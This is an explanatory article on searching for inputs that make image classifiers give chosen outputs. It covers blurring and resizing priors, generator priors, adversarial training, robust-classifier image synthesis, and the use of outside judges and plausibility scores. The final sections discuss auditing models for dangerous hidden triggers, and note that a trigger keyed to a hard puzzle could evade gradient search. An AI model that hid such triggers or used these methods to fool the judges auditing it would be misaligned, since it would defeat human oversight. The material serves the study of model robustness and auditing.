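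The blur also removes the starting noise, which the gradient alone would leave mostly unchanged. If the noise is independent from pixel to pixel, one pass with these weights cuts its typical size to three-eighths of what it was. Badger turns the blur off for the last 25 steps so that details can form.

This produced a more realistic ant, though the class scores fluctuated more during the search. Different starting noise brought out different parts of an object. Searches for "tractor" sometimes produced a tyre tread, sometimes the side of a wheel and sometimes a smokestack. Keyboard images had consistent keys but no consistent letters. Some images contained small, very bright spots that made the rest look dim.

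Resizing got rid of most of these spots. During the first three-quarters of the search, the program also cycles the image through widths of 256, 198, 160, 180 and 200 pixels. This is meant to disrupt patterns that depend on exact pixel positions, while a picture of a lion stays recognizable when it is a little smaller. Expectation over Transformation uses much the same idea to make adversarial patches survive small shifts. Badger also varied the brightness at random, but only by about 0.01%, which can't have mattered much.

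The soccer balls and tennis balls became clearer, and Badger calls one badger's profile unmistakable. Of 16 starts for "lion", about half produced a face and mane, and others produced a paw. Some classes hardly improved. The resizing also made the picture slide towards the bottom right as the search went on, because Badger's first resizing method tends to copy the upper-left pixel of each group when it shrinks an image. Badger fixed this by switching to a method that averages the pixels.

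A further refinement runs the search at several scales in turn, starting at 299 pixels and enlarging the image twice, with the blur gradually weakening within each stage. This made the pictures somewhat clearer, but they stayed noisy, and no adjustment to the search helped much. Changing the network did help, and the same kind of search gave more coherent pictures on GoogLeNet, which has 22 layers, than on InceptionV3, which has 48 and is the better classifier. Badger judged the pictures by eye and admits that this measure is subjective, but the comparison suggests that a network's accuracy on photographs is a poor guide to what its found inputs look like.

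If the search starts from a photograph, the photograph can also serve as the prior. With blurring and resizing, Badger turned flowers into a castle tower and dalmatians into huskies. The huskies had grey stripes, and in one case the dog's brown irises became blue.

Even the recognisable images are not quite natural. On GoogLeNet, the search for "barbell" added an arm, "stove" had flames far too large for a kitchen, and the people in "neck brace" had animal-like faces. ImageNet has many dogs but no classes that depend on telling human faces apart. Blurring and resizing make an image look more like pictures in general, but they add no information about barbells, so the barbell and its arm still come entirely from what the classifier associates with the label.

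### Priors learned from data

A learned prior replaces rules such as "neighbouring pixels are similar" with a second network. The usual choice is a generator G, which a developer has trained to turn a short list of random numbers u into a realistic picture. The searcher adjusts u instead of the pixels and runs the classifier f on x = G(u). The chain rule adds one factor to the gradient from the earlier sections:

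∇ᵤL = J_G(u)ᵀ J_f(x)ᵀ g

The classifier's part of the gradient still includes a change for every pixel, including meaningless changes. Multiplying it by the generator's transposed Jacobian keeps only the part that small changes to the generator's input u can produce. The search therefore cannot add static if no small change to u produces it.

The restriction also limits which outputs the search can reach. A generator with 128 inputs can vary a picture in at most 128 directions, while a complete list of 1,000 logits sets up to 1,000 conditions, so an exact match is usually impossible unless the target logits came from one of the generator's own pictures. Reaching a chosen label is much easier. Generators are trained on typical values of u and may produce unrealistic pictures far from those values, so searchers commonly penalise unusual values of u as well.

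A generator can be misleading when the goal is to recover the original input. Suppose the target is the embedding of a stranger's face and the embedding contains nothing about the ears. Without a prior, the search might leave noise there, and anyone could see that this part of the picture was unreliable. If the search uses a generator, the face will have convincing ears, but they may look nothing like the stranger's.

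Diffusion models combine a prior and a classifier differently. They start from noise and remove it in many small steps, each of which can include a move along a classifier's gradient to steer the picture towards a chosen class. This only helps if the gradient is informative. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) points out that changing an image to suit an ordinary classifier produces imperceptible and meaningless changes, so it steers with an adversarially trained classifier instead.

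### Training against the search

Adversarial training changes the network itself. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulated it, minimises the average of the worst loss within a perturbation budget:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

x is a training image, y its correct label and δ the perturbation. Finding the inner maximum is an untargeted adversarial search, so the trainer runs projected gradient descent on each image, then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. With seven search steps per image, each update takes eight backward passes instead of one.

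A hypothetical example shows why this changes what a later search finds. A classifier has to tell cats from dogs using 101 numbers. The first describes the animal's shape and is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but it has the wrong sign in one picture out of ten. The other hundred describe faint textures and are always 0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs.

A classifier that adds up all 101 numbers gives a typical cat 1 + 100 · 0.05 = 6, and an oddly shaped cat −1 + 5 = 4. It outputs "cat" whenever the sum is positive, so it is always right. But an attacker who can change every number by 0.1 can lower a typical cat's shape number from 1 to 0.9 and each texture number from 0.05 to −0.05, which makes the sum 0.9 − 5 = −4.1. The attacker can do the same to every picture.

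| Classifier | Accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Change needed to turn a typical cat into a "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds shape and textures | 100% | 0% | about 0.06 in every number |
| Uses shape only | 90% | 90% | more than 1 in the shape |

Adversarial training selects the second classifier, because any weight on the textures makes the worst case worse. The search depends on the last column. On the first classifier, the gradient has equal entries for all 101 numbers, and the search produces a cat with slightly wrong textures. On the second, only the shape has a nonzero derivative, so the search can't change the answer without changing the shape.

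The textures in this example are what Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features, and a classifier that stops using them loses ten percentage points of accuracy. The loss can be larger on real images. In 2019, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues reported in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* that their adversarially trained ResNet-50 was 45% accurate on ImageNet. The ordinary ResNet-50 that Jacobsen and colleagues used for comparison was about 75% accurate.

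### The same search on a robust network

That inaccurate network was very good for generating images. Santurkar and colleagues ran targeted projected gradient descent on it without blurring, resizing or a generator, and got pictures that people can recognise as the target class. They show randomly selected results instead of the best ones, which makes the demonstration more convincing.

During training on ImageNet, the perturbation could have an L2 length of at most 3, which is a typical change of 0.008 per colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. Image generation allowed a length of 40, or about 0.1 per value. The pictures still look right at 13 times the training distance, but this is an empirical finding. The min-max training objective doesn't guarantee it, because it only covers perturbations up to the training limit.

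The search does use some prior information, which comes from the starting image. To generate a picture of a given class, Santurkar and colleagues fit a multivariate normal distribution to the training images of that class, at a quarter of the resolution, and draw the starting image from it. This image already has roughly the usual colours and layout of the class. They expect a richer starting distribution to give better samples. But the starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the search also turned photographs of other things into images of the target class, and crude animal sketches into realistic-looking animals.

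The network must still have learned the right features. A classifier trained only to separate horses from zebras, with the change to each pixel limited separately, apparently associated horses with blue sky. Using it to turn a zebra into a horse didn't produce a plausible horse. Santurkar and colleagues expect harder datasets to prevent this, since a network can't separate 1,000 classes well from the background alone.

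The search can also target a single hidden unit. Building on work by Engstrom and colleagues, Santurkar's group increased one number in the network's last hidden layer while penalising changes outside a selected area. This let them add features such as grass or sky to part of a photograph. The target specifies only that number, and the search determines the rest.

None of this makes the search better at recovering the original input. In one test, the experimenters blanked out a square of a photograph and let the search fill it in by raising the score of the correct class, with a penalty on changes elsewhere. Some of the failures fitted the rest of the scene well but showed something other than the original. In another test, they enlarged pictures that they had shrunk by a factor of eight. The results look much sharper than those of bicubic interpolation, a standard way of enlarging images.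 But most of the added sharpness was plausible detail rather than recovered detail, since the signal-to-noise ratio against the true pictures rose only from 21.30 to 21.53 decibels, which corresponds to a squared error about 5% lower.

### Judges outside the network

Testing whether found inputs resemble real data requires a measure that the search didn't optimise. A score from another network is the easiest to get, but the scores of Santurkar and colleagues show how it can mislead.

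The Inception Score is high when a separate classifier is confident about each generated image and its labels vary across the set. The Fréchet Inception Distance compares a network's activations on generated and real images, and a lower distance is better. The table compares the robust classifier with BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time.

| Images | Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | Inception Score, ImageNet | Fréchet distance, ImageNet |
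|---|---|---|---|
| Real training images | 11.2 | 331.9 | |
| BigGAN | 9.22 | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Search on a robust classifier | 7.5 | 259.0 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the search beat BigGAN on Inception Score but did much worse on the other measure. Santurkar and colleagues explain that their images are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to transfer between networks. The images are therefore likely to make the judging classifier unusually confident, which raises the Inception Score. BigGAN had an advantage on the other measure because it is trained to produce pictures that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The search's images were also slightly smaller, at 224 pixels compared with 256 for BigGAN.

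Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images for one ImageNet network and gave them to another with the same design but different initial weights. The second network chose the same label for 64% of the images, but both networks were at least 99% confident for only 6%. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, the share with the same label was 17% to 21%, compared with 0.1% by chance. Checking with a second network therefore filters out many fooling images, but it is much less useful once the search can use that network's scores too. When evolution maximized the average confidence of three different networks, that average still exceeded 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes.

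Human judgment is the final test of whether a found input resembles real data, and experiments provide direct evidence that attacks on robust networks affect it. The essay *Ironing Out the Squiggles* describes work by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo, who adversarially trained several image classifiers and then searched for perturbations of length up to 30. Two ordinary ImageNet pictures are typically about 130 apart, so this is a visible but modest change. The perturbations changed both the classifier's label and the category that human participants chose, while random perturbations of the same length had no effect on people. Participants saw each picture for at most 0.8 seconds, so the result is weak evidence of what they would have chosen with more time.

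The same essay describes an attack on a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained adversarially. The attack made little progress until the allowed change reached a length of about 4. At that size, it deleted part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4, or the left side of an 8 to make a 3. Most of the change was what a person would have erased, but some meaningless speckled pixels remained. Mądry and colleagues warn that other kinds of attack can still succeed.

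### A score for plausibility

Some searches need natural inputs even though nobody wants a picture. Suppose an auditor suspects that a model behaves dangerously on certain inputs that don't occur in its tests, and uses the gradient to look for them. If the search returns noise, it has shown that the model can produce the output. It hasn't shown that any input a user might plausibly send would trigger it. The obvious fix is to add a differentiable score of plausibility, for example the logarithm of the probability p(x) that a generative model assigns to the input:

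L(x) = L_output(x) − λ · log p(x)

Here λ sets the weight given to plausibility. Nguyen and colleagues suggested a similar approach as a defence in 2014. A classifier learns only how probable each label is given the image, but a model that also estimated the probability of the image itself could discount confident labels on improbable images. They couldn't test the idea because the generative models of the time didn't scale to ImageNet.

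A plausibility score is also the output of a known function, so requiring a high score only adds another output constraint, which nonsense inputs can satisfy too.

This can happen even when the score has no errors in the usual sense. For example, the score could be the density of the normal distribution that Santurkar and colleagues fit to the images of a class. The density is highest at the average image, which for most classes is a blur that resembles no photograph. With 784 pixels that all vary, the density there is about 10¹⁷⁰ times the density at a typical draw from the same distribution. A search for the most plausible input would therefore move toward the blur. Searching for an input with a typical score instead of the highest one avoids this, but the draws are only starting images, which the search still had to turn into pictures.

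A network trained on examples of nonsense can still fail to recognise new nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues put their fooling images in an extra class, retrained the network, evolved new images against it and added those as well. On digits, evolution still produced many unrecognisable images that the retrained network labelled with 99.99% confidence. Repeating the process for 15 rounds didn't help, even though fooling images made up a quarter of the training set by then.

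On ImageNet, a single round of retraining cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers then tested the retrained network on 70 pictures from a website where people breed images with the same kind of formula, choosing the ones they like. Many of these pictures are recognisable, and the original network often gave them sensible labels, but the retrained network put 45 of them into the class for fooling images. It had evidently learned to detect the formula's drawing style, which is a reasonable way to catch fooling images drawn by that formula. Used as a score of plausibility, it would reject good pictures, and a gradient search, which doesn't use the formula, might get past it. The researchers didn't report trying one.

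*Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues that a learned function can be right on virtually every natural input and still be unsafe as the target of a huge search, because the search looks for the unnatural inputs on which the function is wrong. In a 2018 exchange that the essay quotes, the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether better training could remove such inputs. Yudkowsky predicted that gradient descent would always leave some for a powerful enough search to find, and that no realistic amount of extra computing power would change this. Christiano thought that classifying every perturbed image correctly takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them, but that adversarial training would probably work with enough of both.

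The essay tentatively sides with Christiano, mainly because of the experiments by Gaziv and colleagues, which show that robust networks and people can share a weakness. But those experiments cover small changes to photographs, where the trainer can assume that any image close to a photograph of a dog still shows a dog. One reader objects that this assumption has no counterpart in wider problems. To train a plausibility score adversarially on arbitrary inputs, somebody would have to label the strange inputs the search finds, which is slow and expensive, and the labellers may have blind spots too.

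Even a perfect measure of plausibility would not make every trigger easy to find. A model could contain a check that responds only to the solution of a hard puzzle, such as the two prime factors of a very large number. Those two numbers would be plausible as text, but finding them would be as hard as solving the puzzle. For triggers that are easier to find, the auditor can keep one judge, either a person or a separately trained model, out of the loss and consult it only after the search has stopped. An input that passes has not been optimised against that judge, but it may still exploit a weakness that both judges share, as with the fooling images that transferred between networks.
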